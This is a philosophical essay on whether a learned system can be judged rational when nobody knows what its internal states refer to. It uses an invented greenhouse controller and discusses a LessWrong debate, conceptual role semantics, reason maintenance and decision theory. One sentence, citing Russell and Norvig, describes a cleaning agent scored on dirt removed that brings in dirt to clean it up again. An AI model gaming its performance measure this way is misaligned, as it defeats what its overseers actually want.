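# Judging whether a learned system is rational when nobody knows what its internal states refer to

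## The question, the terms and a worked example

A **learned system** is one whose internal workings come from training on data or feedback rather than being written by hand. Examples include large language models and smaller networks that sort images or run equipment. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on a chosen task. Engineers choose the task and the data, but they don't choose what each internal part will stand for, and they often can't tell after training.

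Some of these parts are **internal true-false states**. Such a state takes one of two values and affects what the system does, as if it marked some claim as true or false. The **decision rule** maps these states to a choice. Engineers may know all the values and the whole rule without knowing what the claims are. People still disagree about whether a system understood only this far can count as rational, and about what a long run of good results proves about it. A version of this dispute appeared in the comments on Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), a blog post on the meaning of "ought", but the underlying questions are older and come from the philosophy of mind, the theory of knowledge and the design of artificial agents.

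### A greenhouse controller

An invented example shows the difficulty. A grower trains a controller on old records from a greenhouse. The trained controller's actions depend only on two internal bits, P and Q. It opens the roof vent when P is true and Q is false, and otherwise keeps it shut. The grower tests it for 1,000 days and works out each evening, from the state of the air and the plants, whether the vent should have been open or shut. The controller chose correctly on 940 days. That 94 per cent is its **track record**, the observed frequency with which a system's predictions or choices turned out well.

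Nobody knows whether P stands for the air being humid, the humidity sensor reading high, or the plants having been watered the day before. The three agree on every day in the training and test data, so they fit the values of P equally well. They agree because watering makes the air humid, humid air raises the sensor reading, and in this greenhouse no fog ever drifted in and the sensor never failed.

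A state's **referent** is the thing, quantity or condition it stands for. If P is about the air, its referent is the humidity in the greenhouse. A state's **content** is what it represents about its referent, here that the humidity is high. A state can be correct or mistaken only because it has content. With this content, P is correct if it is true on a muggy day and mistaken if it is true on a dry one.

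A state can represent something only if it can also be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. If P likewise stood for whatever triggers it, P could never be wrong, and we could not say that it marks a claim as true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds a difficulty from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A dog causes brain activity through several steps, such as the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina, and correlation alone gives no reason to pick one of them as what the activity is about. Watering, humid air and a high reading form a similar chain leading to P. Many philosophical theories of what determines the choice appeal to what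 training or evolution selected a state to do.

Two days that are not in the data would separate the three candidates. On the first, fog drifts in after a day without watering, so the air is humid and the reading is high, but the watering candidate is false. On the second, again after a day without watering, the sensor sticks at a high reading in dry air, so only the sensor candidate is true. Suppose P stands for one of the three and makes no mistake on these days. Then P would be true on both days if it stands for the sensor candidate, only on the foggy day if it stands for humid air, and on neither if it stands for watering.

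Such a change between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use is a **distribution shift**. It causes failures when a system relies on a **proxy**, a quantity that accompanies the intended one in the training data but can separate from it later. If the grower cares about the air, then the sensor reading and the watering are both proxies for it, and a controller that relies on either will do well only as long as that proxy tracks the air. Russell and Norvig (1995) give an example from nature in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its behaviour assumes that it still has the ball, which had always been true before.

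A track record concerns the choices of the system as a whole. **Demonstrated correspondence** is evidence that one internal state varies with one feature of the world, and that the system uses the state because of this relationship. Researchers obtain this evidence mainly through probes and interventions. A **probe** is a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. An **intervention** is a deliberate change to an internal state, or to a feature of the world, to see what follows.

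Millière and Buckner show how the two fit together in a language model that has to make a verb agree with its subject. Researchers train a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. The researchers therefore remove the information, leave the rest of the activity alone, and check whether the verbs stop agreeing. In the greenhouse, the decision rule already shows that flipping P moves the vent whenever Q is false. We still need to test what affects P, by running a humidifier on a day without watering, or disconnecting the sensor, and seeing whether P changes.

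A system can have either sort of evidence without the other. The controller with 940 good days has a good track record but no demonstrated correspondence. Another controller might have a bit that tracks humidity perfectly and a rule that opens the vent at the wrong times, which would give it a demonstrated correspondence but a poor track record.

People often credit successful systems with a **world model**, internal information that can be used to predict how the environment behaves. P and Q alone hardly qualify, since nobody could work out from two bits how fast the air will dry once the vent is open. Millière and Buckner use the term more narrowly, for a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and that the system's behaviour depends on.

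### Four questions about the controller

Arguments about such systems tend to slide between four questions:

1. Does P have a referent?
2. Does anyone know what it is?
3. Is the controller rational?
4. Does anyone know that it is?

The first distinction is between a state whose referent is unknown and a state that has no referent. A boiler gauge whose label has worn off still measures something, even if a visitor can't say what, while a dial painted on the wall measures nothing, so there is nothing for the visitor to find out. P could be like the worn gauge. The frog is a real example from neuroscience. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still debate what exactly its activity represents.

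P alone could also be like the painted dial. Suppose another controller has the same decision rule, but training has made P true and Q false on nearly all days that call for an open vent. On nearly all other days, the two bits take any of the other three combinations, more or less haphazardly. The pair then matches the need for ventilation, with some exceptions, but P on its own may not stand for any condition. If the exceptions come to 60 days in 1,000, this controller has the same record of 940 as the first.

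Lacking a referent is also different from lacking meaning. Baker and colleagues say that a state can represent an imagined unicorn, and they contrast meaningful claims with a nonsense sentence such as "all blergs floop", which has no defined truth value. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument that people understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" through their connections with other concepts, even though these terms have no clear referent in the world. So failing to find an object that P refers to would not by itself show that P is meaningless.

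The remaining two questions are whether a system is rational and whether anyone knows that it is. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston accuses several philosophers of missing this kind of distinction. One of them, Keith Lehrer, had argued that a person to whom something looks red cannot justifiably believe that it is red without also having the information that the lighting and the observer are normal. Alston asks why it is not enough that they *are* normal. The extra information matters when the person wants to establish that the belief is justified, which goes beyond having a justified belief. Alston's examples mostly concern a single believer, whereas in the greenhouse the two levels belong to different parties: the controller makes the choices and the grower tries to assess them. If anything, this makes confusing the levels harder to excuse, because the grower's ignorance of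 P is a fact about the grower. Rationality may still require more of the controller than it has, but that needs a separate argument.

The four questions are partly dependent on one another. Nobody can know what P refers to if it refers to nothing, and nobody can know that the controller is rational if it isn't. Each pair of questions therefore allows three combinations of answers (yes and yes, yes and no, no and no), so there are nine in all. Most of the disagreement is over which of the nine can occur. The hardest case to settle is the one where nobody knows what P refers to but somebody claims to know that the controller is rational.

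### What "rational" could mean here

A rational agent can be mistaken. Russell and Norvig describe a man who sees an old friend across an empty street, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational, because on their account rationality depends on expected success given what the agent has perceived. An agent with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful but not more rational. They do consider it irrational to step into a busy road without looking, because looking first was possible and a better choice.

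Suppose, using invented figures, that opening the vent is worth 10 to the grower on a day that needs it, because it prevents mould, and −5 on a day that does not, because heat is lost. Keeping it shut is worth 0. If the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the day needs ventilation, the expected value of opening is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Opening is then a good decision, even though it will turn out badly on about one such day in five. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. Opening is then a bad decision, even though it will turn out well about one time in ten. So the 60 bad days in the test need not all reflect irrational choices, and some of the 940 good days may have been luck.

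It remains to say what makes a bet sound, and philosophers have more than one standard for that. Three matter here.

A system is consistent if its states and choices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. These attitudes are incoherent together, even though each may be fine alone.

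A system responds to evidence if it marks claims as true when it has good reason to. This is part of what the same article calls substantive rationality, which covers reasons for action as well as reasons for belief. Betting one's life savings on a horse race fails that wider standard, even if the plan fits the gambler's other attitudes.

The last standard is choice that serves the system's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. This standard overlaps with consistency, as the bicycle case shows. For an artificial system, we must also decide whose ends count. Russell and Norvig have outside observers set the measure of success, and they warn against choosing it badly. A cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it removes, for example, may bring in a load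 of dirt each morning and clean it up again. For the controller, the measure of success is the grower's evening verdict.

At first sight, the grower can check the last standard without knowing what any of the states refer to. This takes a measure of success and a count of outcomes, which came to 940. The grower can check consistency only in part. Anyone can confirm that the controller always does the same thing with the same values of P and Q, but whether P and Q can both be true depends on what they mean. They can't if P means that the air is humid and Q that it is dry, but they can if Q instead means that it is freezing outside.

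Response to evidence looks the hardest of the three to check. A high reading is conclusive if P is about the reading, good evidence if P is about the air, and weaker evidence if P is about yesterday's watering, so nobody can say how well the evidence supports P without knowing which claim P marks as true. Russell and Norvig's definition leaves open whether P needs a referent. They write that what is rational at a given moment depends on the performance measure, what the agent has perceived so far, the actions it can perform, and what it knows about the environment. The first three don't require P to refer to anything, but knowledge of the environment has to be about something.

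There are four main positions on this situation. The first is that nobody should call the controller rational before finding out what P and Q refer to, because until then nobody can tell whether it has good reasons for anything it does. The second is that rationality depends only on what P does inside the system, including which inputs set it and which choices it leads to. The third is that a good enough track record justifies calling the controller rational, whatever P may be. The fourth is that training and use have already given P a referent, so P can be right or wrong about the greenhouse even while nobody knows what it refers to.

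## The view that referents must be found before a system is called rational

In June 2011, a commenter whose account is now deleted clearly defended the first of the four positions under Will Sawin's post *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* on the forum LessWrong. In an argument with Sawin that began with moral words, the commenter held that a meaningful string of symbols must refer to something physical, and that a string with no physical referent is as meaningless as a row of random characters. Sawin answered that such a string can have other properties that matter, including its place in the code of a brain.

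To show this, Sawin described two imaginary AIs. Each marks certain objects that have no referents as true or false. In the first AI, these objects influence how it forms other objects that do have referents, and Sawin thought it fair to call this AI's thinking irrational. In the second, the objects influence the AI's choices, and Sawin thought that this AI could be thinking rationally.

The greenhouse controller shows why the two might differ. Suppose it also estimated the humidity and had a third bit, R, that refers to nothing. If R raises the estimate whenever R is true, the estimate changes for reasons unrelated to the air. If R only makes the controller more likely to open the vent, every estimate stays as accurate as before.

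The commenter rejected the second verdict, arguing that unless we can map the objects back to physical reality, our only basis for calling the AI rational is "pure statistical experience", and the AI might just have been "incredibly lucky".

### The argument in steps

The commenter spread the argument over several replies. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. An AI thinks rationally if its true-false objects correspond to physically existing things, and if this correspondence lets it build decision rules that match reality within a computable range of uncertainty.
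2. Knowledge is physical. One thing holds an accurate picture of another only if their states correlate, and the correlation can arise only through interaction.
3. An observer who knows that an AI is rational must therefore be correlated with what makes it rational, which by step 1 is the correspondence between its objects and the world.
4. An observer who knows this correspondence has found the referents.
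5. An observer who has not found them has only a record of good decisions, which may be luck.
6. To whatever degree observers are ignorant of the referents, they are ignorant of whether the AI is rational.
7. If nobody could find the referents even in principle, the concept of rationality does not apply to the AI.

The second step comes from a passage on thermodynamics that the commenter quoted. It mentions the Szilard engine, an imaginary machine with a single gas molecule in a box. Someone who knows which half of the box holds the molecule can get a little work from it by sliding in a partition and letting the molecule push it like a piston, but they have to observe the molecule to know which half it is in. The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information also ties the information a state carries to what the state reliably varies with.

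Step 2 is plausible, but it doesn't fully support step 3. Someone who compares a sealed watch with a time signal every day for a year learns that the watch keeps good time. Each comparison is a physical interaction with the watch, but none reveals how its parts are arranged. The grower's 1,000 evening checks are the same kind of interaction. The idea that knowledge is physical correlation is therefore compatible with learning from a track record, which only the definition in step 1 rules out.

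Step 6 doesn't follow even if we accept that definition, because an observer can know that some correspondence exists without knowing which one. Suppose the grower is sure that P stands for humid air, a high sensor reading or yesterday's watering, and thinks the three equally likely. The grower is then certain that P has a referent, despite having only 33 per cent confidence in each candidate. Conversely, a visitor might know exactly what P and Q stand for but be unable to tell whether the controller uses them well, because the visitor doesn't know the decision rule.

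The commenter had relied on the same gap earlier in the thread, when Sawin asked which physical thing "wrong" refers to. The commenter replied that one can have good evidence that a referent exists without being able to produce it, as with consciousness, which changes when the underlying matter changes. By that standard, the grower can also be confident about P. When Sawin suggested that someone might prove that a program always decides rationally, the commenter also conceded that an observer can have "degrees of certainty" about an AI's rationality without full knowledge of its referents. Given that concession, a good record is some evidence of rationality, and the dispute is over how strong that evidence is.

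### What a known referent would add

The view is more convincing as a claim about explanation and prediction. Suppose the grower wants to install the same controller in a second greenhouse on the coast, where fog drifts in on 60 days a year when nobody has watered. On those days the sensor works, Q is false, and the vent should be open. With the values used earlier, opening the vent is worth 10 a day and keeping it shut is worth 0. The controller gains 600 from those days if P follows the humidity of the air or the sensor reading, but nothing if P follows yesterday's watering.

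The record of 940 good days is the same in all three cases, so the grower can't use it to predict which result to expect, but could if they knew what P follows. Knowing this would also explain the record: the controller chose well because P was correlated with humid air, and it should keep choosing well as long as that correlation lasts. If the controller was merely lucky, there is no such explanation and no reason to expect more good days.

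This is a good reason to look inside the controller, but it supports a slightly different requirement from the commenter's. The prediction depends on what sets P, and knowing that may not settle what P stands for. Suppose the grower traces the wiring and finds that P becomes true exactly when the sensor reads above 80 per cent. The grower can now predict that P will be true on a foggy day, and also on a dry day when the sensor sticks at a high reading. These predictions are the same whether P is about the air, and so mistaken on the dry day, or about the reading, and so correct on both days.

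Researchers who study the frog's brain are in a similar situation, since they know what triggers the snap but not what the brain activity represents. So the best argument for the first position supports requiring a demonstrated correspondence, which doesn't require settling what the internal states refer to.

### From "we do not know" to "it does not apply"

The seventh step is the boldest, and it can mean two things. The commenter may have meant the case Sawin stipulated, where the objects have no referents to find. The conclusion then follows from step 1, since an AI without referents can't have the correspondence it requires. But Sawin designed the example to challenge the definition in step 1, so repeating that definition doesn't answer the challenge.

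The commenter might instead have meant an AI whose objects have referents that nobody can ever discover. In that case, the commenter would be inferring a fact about the AI from a limit on what observers can discover, which is the confusion of levels that Alston described.

One could defend the step by holding that a claim is empty if no evidence could bear on it. The commenter leaned toward this view elsewhere in the thread, complaining that claims about non-physical referents can't be falsified. But observers can gather plenty of evidence about whether an AI with undiscoverable referents is rational, for example by putting it in unfamiliar conditions and seeing whether it still chooses well. The evidence might never be conclusive, but it would be enough to make the word "rational" meaningful.

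### People and animals

People called one another rational for thousands of years before anyone knew that neurons existed. If knowing that someone is rational required decoding their brain, nobody would ever have known that anyone was rational, which is hard to believe.

The commenter's remarks about Bugs Bunny suggest a fair reply. Two people can talk about Bugs, the commenter wrote, because the patterns in their brains share a great deal of information. Neither person needs to look inside the other's brain. Similarly, we often know what someone's belief is about without knowing how the brain stores it. If a man picks up an umbrella and says that it is raining, we know which belief led to his choice, and we can check it by looking out of the window. So finding referents need not involve decoding hardware, and most people would easily meet the requirement. The grower, however, can't ask the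 controller about P.

The reply works less well for animals, which can't tell us what they believe. Observers have to go by behaviour, which can mislead them. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle looks sensible until someone takes its ball away. But an experimenter can expose the problem this way without knowing anything about the beetle's nervous system. Experimenters learn more from such tests than from many days of ordinary observation, because they can choose conditions in which a sensible animal and a rigid one would act differently.

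### Numbers, King Lear and type-checkers

Another commenter, asr, argued against the idea that referents must be physical, giving the examples of infinite cardinals, King Lear and a type-checker. In each case people or programs seem to reason soundly about something that isn't a physical object.

Infinite cardinals are the sizes of infinite collections. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every collection, even an infinite one, is smaller than the collection of all its subcollections. The proof starts by assuming that each member can be paired with a subcollection so that no subcollection is left out. The members that do not belong to their own partners form a subcollection, so some member, m, must be paired with it. Since this subcollection contains exactly the members outside their own partners, m belongs to it if and only if m does not. This is a contradiction, so no such pairing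 exists. The proof is valid whether or not the universe contains infinitely many of anything.

King Lear is a simpler case. It is a mistake to say he has two daughters rather than three, even though the king in the play never lived.

A type-checker is a program that looks for certain errors in other programs, often before they run. For example, it might reject an instruction to multiply a name by a date. Bowman (2018), in *Untyped Programs Don't Exist*, explains that the programmer has to prove properties of the program in a form that a machine can check. These properties belong to the program, which can run on many different physical machines.

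The deleted commenter replied that mental models are simply arrangements of matter in a brain. In asr's view, this missed what people compare when they compare two mental models. The models could be very similar even if one person thought with superconducting wires in liquid helium. It also makes no sense to ask what a mental model weighs, as one could ask of a toaster. By then asr doubted that they disagreed about anything testable.

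They did disagree about something, because the commenter confuses what a state is made of with what it refers to. Every machine state is made of matter. If that were enough to give a state a physical referent, the dial painted on the wall would refer to its own paint, P would have had a referent from the start, and the requirement to find referents would exclude nothing.

A better reply is to allow more kinds of referent. *Mixed Reference*, another LessWrong essay, describes two ways for sentences to refer, through causal links to physical things and through comparison with a model that axioms pin down. *Logical Pinpointing* works through the second for the whole numbers. It starts with 0 and the axiom that every number has a successor. This allows a loop in which the successor of 1 is 0, so a second axiom states that 0 is not the successor of any number. A loop could still begin further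 along, with 3 being the same number as 1. Then 0 and 2 would have the same successor, so a third axiom states that numbers with the same successor are the same number. These axioms still allow separate chains that never connect to 0, and excluding them takes more work. Once they are excluded, only the numbers fit, and nobody has had to point at an object.

The two ways can also combine. Suppose one pile has two apples and another has three. The product of the two numbers is six partly because of how many apples are in each pile and partly because of arithmetic. P might likewise stand for a calculated quantity, such as the humidity multiplied by the hours since the vent last opened, which no single object in the greenhouse displays. A researcher who checked only simple conditions would miss it and might wrongly conclude that P has no referent.

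asr's examples show that a referent need not be physical. With this wider notion of a referent, the examples are consistent with the requirement that referents be found first, because the referent is known in each one. Mathematicians know what infinite cardinals are, readers know who Lear is, and the designers of a type-checker know what its marks mean, which is much of the reason for trusting it.

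Arithmetic is a bigger problem for Sawin's verdict on the first AI. It has no physical referents of its own, yet it properly influences what we believe about apples. If "no referents" means only "no physical referents", an AI could form beliefs about the world in the way Sawin described and still be rational.

The history of heat is harder to reconcile with the commenter's view. *Reductive Reference* recounts that the physicist Sadi Carnot formulated a precursor of the second law of thermodynamics while using the caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. Whether "caloric" referred to nothing or had always referred to energy moving between bodies, Carnot reasoned well with the term before anyone knew which was true. People could compare his conclusions with the performance of real engines without first settling what heat was, which counts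 against the possible reply that nobody *knew* his reasoning was good until physicists had replaced caloric.

### States that mark what ought to happen

Sawin's own concern was the word "ought". *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* responds to the blogger lukeprog, who had written that "ought" claims are about either the world of *is* or the world of *is not*, and that the second did not interest him. Sawin replied that lukeprog presumably wants to work out what to do, and that this reasoning ends in a claim about what he ought to do, which facts about the world do not supply. Sawin argued that facts and ought-claims together contain all the information needed for correct decisions. In his view, "I ought to do X" refers to nothing that exists, yet using such claims does not impair his reasoning.

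The controller must also weigh outcomes against each other, because even a perfect description of the air wouldn't settle how much a little mould matters compared with a little lost heat. A bit could affect the vent by marking mould prevention as more important than saving heat, without describing anything in the greenhouse. If P were such a bit, a search for the condition it tracks would fail, but that failure wouldn't be evidence that the controller was irrational.

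The deleted commenter thought that "wrong" does have a physical referent, a pattern in the speaker's brain. On this account, a sane person who says "murder is wrong" conveys the same information as one who says "I believe murder is wrong". Wei Dai, another participant, identified the problem with this kind of account in a separate exchange under the post. A tired diner asks his friend Bob what to order, and Bob works out an answer. If "you should order X" meant only that Bob's calculation produced X, it would be true even if Bob had calculated wrongly. Likewise, if "wrong" referred only to a pattern in the speaker's brain, no sincere speaker could be mistaken about whether murder is wrong.

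Appealing to what the speaker would think under ideal conditions doesn't solve this, as Sawin's example about water shows. In Bob's language, a substance may be water exactly when Bob would decide that it is, given all the time and intelligence he wanted. But that can't be what Bob means by "water", because to apply that definition he would have to work out what he would decide, which would depend on what he would decide, and so on without end.

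Moral naturalism offers the commenter a better defence. Naturalists hold that moral words refer to ordinary features of the world, and some compare them with "water", which referred to H₂O long before any chemist knew it. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that "good" is unlike "water" because we let scientists tell us what water is, but we don't let them tell us what "good" refers to and don't think we should. Instead, we change our views of what is good when our moral theory changes.

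A related objection involves an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people's use of "good" tracks a different feature of the world than ours does. We would seem to disagree with them about what is good, but the naturalist appears committed to saying that we and they are talking about different things. Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, the view that moral claims can be analysed in naturalistic terms, and argue that such disagreements create no special difficulty for it.

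The requirement cannot be met if Sawin is right, because there is no referent to find. Even if the naturalists are right and there is one, people have been making moral decisions for thousands of years without agreeing on what it is, so by the commenter's standard nobody could be sure that any of those decisions was rational.

The commenter could weaken the requirement and ask for correspondence only from states that describe the world. States that mark what ought to happen would need a different test, such as whether they produce the results the grower wants. But the grower would first have to know which kind of state P is. One way to check, drawn from Sawin's two AIs, is to trace whether P influences any estimates or only the choice. That isn't enough for this controller, because P affects only the vent, and either a belief about humidity or a preference for dry air could do that.

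## The view that what a state does inside the system is enough

Sawin's second AI had true-false objects that influenced its choices but referred to nothing, and he thought it could be rational. Conceptual role semantics, also known as functional role semantics, supports this verdict. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, summarises it as the view that what a representation means depends on the part it plays when an agent perceives, thinks and decides. The theory takes the older idea that a word's meaning is its use and extends it to symbols inside a brain or a computer.

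On this view, the grower can assess P by asking what makes it true, what it combines with and what the controller does as a result. Block also counts what a state would have done with different inputs, so P's role extends beyond the 1,000 days of the test and includes what it would do on a foggy day, even if fog never comes.

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, treats calculation, rather than communication, as the basic use of symbols. Someone adding a column of figures, for example, is using symbols but not normally telling anyone anything. Logical words fit this account best. Suppose a thinker can combine any two thoughts into a third. If the two together obviously imply the third, and the third obviously implies each of them, then the thinker is combining them with "and". We can identify "and" this way without finding an object it refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia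 of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a similar account of "vixen", in which having the concept means being prepared to infer "vixen" from "female fox", and "mammal" from "vixen".

Rapaport defends the boldest version of this view, which is about computers. He argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that rules for manipulating symbols are enough to give the symbols meaning. He is answering John Searle's Chinese Room, an imaginary room where someone who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules. Searle concludes that running a program is not understanding. Block explains that conceptual role semantics instead supports the view that the whole system, of which the person is only one component, could understand Chinese.

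A symbol's actual role includes mistaken uses, such as calling a coyote a dog. If every use counted towards the meaning, nothing would count as a mistake, so the theory needs a way to separate the symbol's proper role from its mistaken uses. This is easier in a designed system, because the designer has written down the proper role.

### Truth maintenance

In the 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a program he first called a truth maintenance system. He later renamed it a reason maintenance system, or RMS, which *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) calls a less deceptive name. RMS keeps track of another program's conclusions. Each conclusion has a node, which RMS labels "in" or "out". The nodes may stand for beliefs, desires or procedures, but Doyle ignores what they stand for because it doesn't affect how RMS operates.

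The labels depend on recorded justifications, most of which have the form "A without B gives c". This means node c should be labeled "in" if every node in set A is "in" and every node in set B is "out". The greenhouse controller's rule has the same form, "P without Q gives V", where V is a node for opening the vent.

*Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1994) sets out two principles for the labels. The first is stability, which requires a node to be in if and only if at least one of its justifications is valid under the current labels. If P is in and Q is out, V must be in. If someone then adds a valid justification for Q, V must go out. The steps would be the same if, as in a stock example, P stood for "Tweety is a bird", Q for "Tweety is a penguin" and V for "Tweety flies".

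The second principle is groundedness. Suppose the only reason for node a is node b, and the only reason for b is a. Labelling both "in" would be stable but circular. RMS therefore also requires a non-circular argument for every node labelled "in".

These principles don't always determine the labels. If a is in whenever b is out, and b is in whenever a is out, then RMS may accept either one but not both. Doyle mentions a reasoner who infers from Nixon being a Quaker that he is a pacifist, and from his being a Republican that he is not. Both rules are reasonable, and the reasoner has to choose between the two conclusions.

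RMS therefore gives a clear sense in which a state can be unjustified even if nobody knows what it is about. V is unjustified if it stays in after P goes out and nothing else supports it. But a well-grounded node can still be false, and RMS doesn't require its beliefs to be logically consistent. Nodes for "the air is humid" and "the air is dry" can both be in if each has a valid reason. To prevent this, the user has to label a contradiction node and add a justification that leads to it from the other two, which requires knowing that the two claims conflict. RMS can work without using what its nodes refer to partly because people who knew this wrote the justifications, but nobody wrote any for the greenhouse controller.

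### Truth as a measure of experience

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) grades statements by the evidence for them. Its basic statements have the form "A is a kind of B", such as "ravens are black things". In the simplest case, something known to be a kind of A is evidence for the statement if it is also a kind of B, and evidence against it if it is not. More general terms also count as evidence. If B is a kind of C, then C is evidence for the statement if A is also a kind of C, and evidence against it otherwise.

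Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, defines the truth value of a statement as a pair of numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in favour, then:

- frequency: f = w⁺ / w
- confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a fixed amount of future evidence, set to 1 by default. If ten pieces of evidence bear on whether ravens are black and nine are favourable, f = 9/10 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91.

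Suppose NARS also has five pieces of evidence from a separate body of experience, only one of them favourable, so that f = 1/5 and c = 5/6. Wang's revision rule recovers the amounts of evidence, 10 and 5, from the confidence values and pools them. The new frequency is (9 + 1)/15, or about 0.67, and the new confidence is 15/16, or about 0.94. The system is now less inclined to call ravens black but more confident in its estimate.

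Nobody has to identify an actual raven to do this calculation. Wang defines the meaning of a term as its experienced relations with other terms. For example, "bird" means nothing to NARS until the system's input relates it to a term such as "animal". Human observers can interpret the terms as they like, but in Wang's view their interpretation is only what the terms mean to them. He calls truth based on the system's experience "subjective, but not arbitrary". He accepts that the world exists independently of the system, but argues that a system with limited knowledge can judge truth only by its experience.

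This also gives Wang an account of rationality. A good inference rule correctly summarises the evidence in its premises, and a system that adapts behaves as if the future will resemble the past. Wang considers this behaviour rational even though many of the system's conclusions will be wrong.

Suppose a greenhouse controller built like NARS counts only days as evidence and has recorded 400 humid days, all of which followed watering. It gives "humid days are watered days" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 400/401. The grower then moves it to the coast, where 60 humid days come from fog, and the frequency falls to 400/460, or about 0.87. The earlier confidence was almost as high as it could be, but it measured only how much evidence the system had, not whether conditions would change. Wang himself says that relying on experience beats guessing if the environment is relatively stable. Whether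 it is stable depends on the greenhouse and its surroundings, so nobody can tell from the controller's internal calculations alone.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

An observer can also test a system's beliefs for coherence without knowing what they refer to. Suppose a controller assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim marked by P and 0.6 to its negation, and treats these probabilities as fair prices for bets. It will then pay 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if the claim is true, and 6 for one that pays 10 if the claim is false. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for 12. Exactly one of them pays out, so the controller gets 10 back and loses 2.

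A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from the controller for 8 and collect 10. The controller avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 10. More generally, nobody can make a Dutch book against degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what P refers to, or even whether the claim is true, because the total payout is the same either way.

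The bookmaker does need to know that one claim denies the other. This is easy to tell for a claim and its negation, but whether two separate bits such as P and Q deny each other again depends on what they mean.

Coherence is also easy to achieve. A controller that is 99 per cent sure every day that the vent should be open, and 1 per cent sure that it should not, is safe from this bookmaker however dry the air is. Its beliefs fit together but don't respond to evidence. RMS can have the opposite fault, because it may hold both a claim and its denial, with a valid reason for each.

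### Choosing contents that make the system rational

Interpretationism, a stronger version of the second position, is the view that a system's states have whatever contents make the system most rational. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* names Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis as central figures of this approach in the 1970s and 1980s, following W. V. Quine in the 1960s.

Dennett pointed out that the best way to predict a chess computer is usually to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves. For him, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system that this strategy predicts reliably. Davidson argued that someone interpreting speakers of an unknown language must assume that they are mostly right and mostly consistent, because otherwise nothing they said could be evidence of what they meant. Lewis asked which beliefs and desires best fit all the physical facts about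 a person, given principles that include assuming the person is reasonable. Block mentions that this kind of charity has a limit, because the other party's concepts are unintelligible to us if even the best interpretation fits badly enough.

The grower could interpret the controller in this way. Suppose P means that the air is humid, Q means that it is freezing outside, and the controller's goals are to prevent mould and save heat. Opening the vent when P is true and Q is false is then sensible. If P instead means that today is Tuesday, the same behaviour is baffling. An interpretationist would therefore prefer the first reading and say that nothing else is needed to make it correct.

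Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, examines a similar approach in cognitive science, in which researchers first interpret a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then use that interpretation to look for its mechanisms. He expects this to work better for tasks such as vision and muscular coordination than for deliberation, where too many factors might be relevant. Opening a vent is more like those tasks than like deliberation.

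### Reading beliefs off choices

Leonard Savage's representation theorem of 1954 shows precisely how an interpreter might infer beliefs and desires from choices. It starts with possible states of the world, such as "today needs ventilation" and "today does not". An act assigns a consequence to each state. The agent ranks all possible acts, and Savage places conditions on the ranking. For example, the ranking must not contain cycles. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. Replacing a consequence with a better one must not make an act worse.

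The interpreter can then work out what the agent believes. If the agent prefers winning a prize when E happens to winning the same prize when F happens, it thinks E is more likely than F. To assign a number to the agent's probability for an event, the interpreter can compare the event with a random draw from balls numbered 1 to 100. If the agent is indifferent between winning the prize if the day needs ventilation and winning it if the ball's number is 80 or lower, its probability that the day needs ventilation is 0.8. The interpreter can also use choices between gambles to work out how much the agent values each consequence.

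Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts meets his conditions, exactly one assignment of probabilities, combined with some scale of values, gives the acts expected values in the same order as the agent's ranking. His theorem requires infinitely many states, but others have proved similar results for finite cases, as *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes.

Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, objects that the theorem yields probabilities only if the interpreter assumes the agent maximises expected value. Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, he replaces each probability p with a number such as 9p + 1 and changes the decision rule to compensate.

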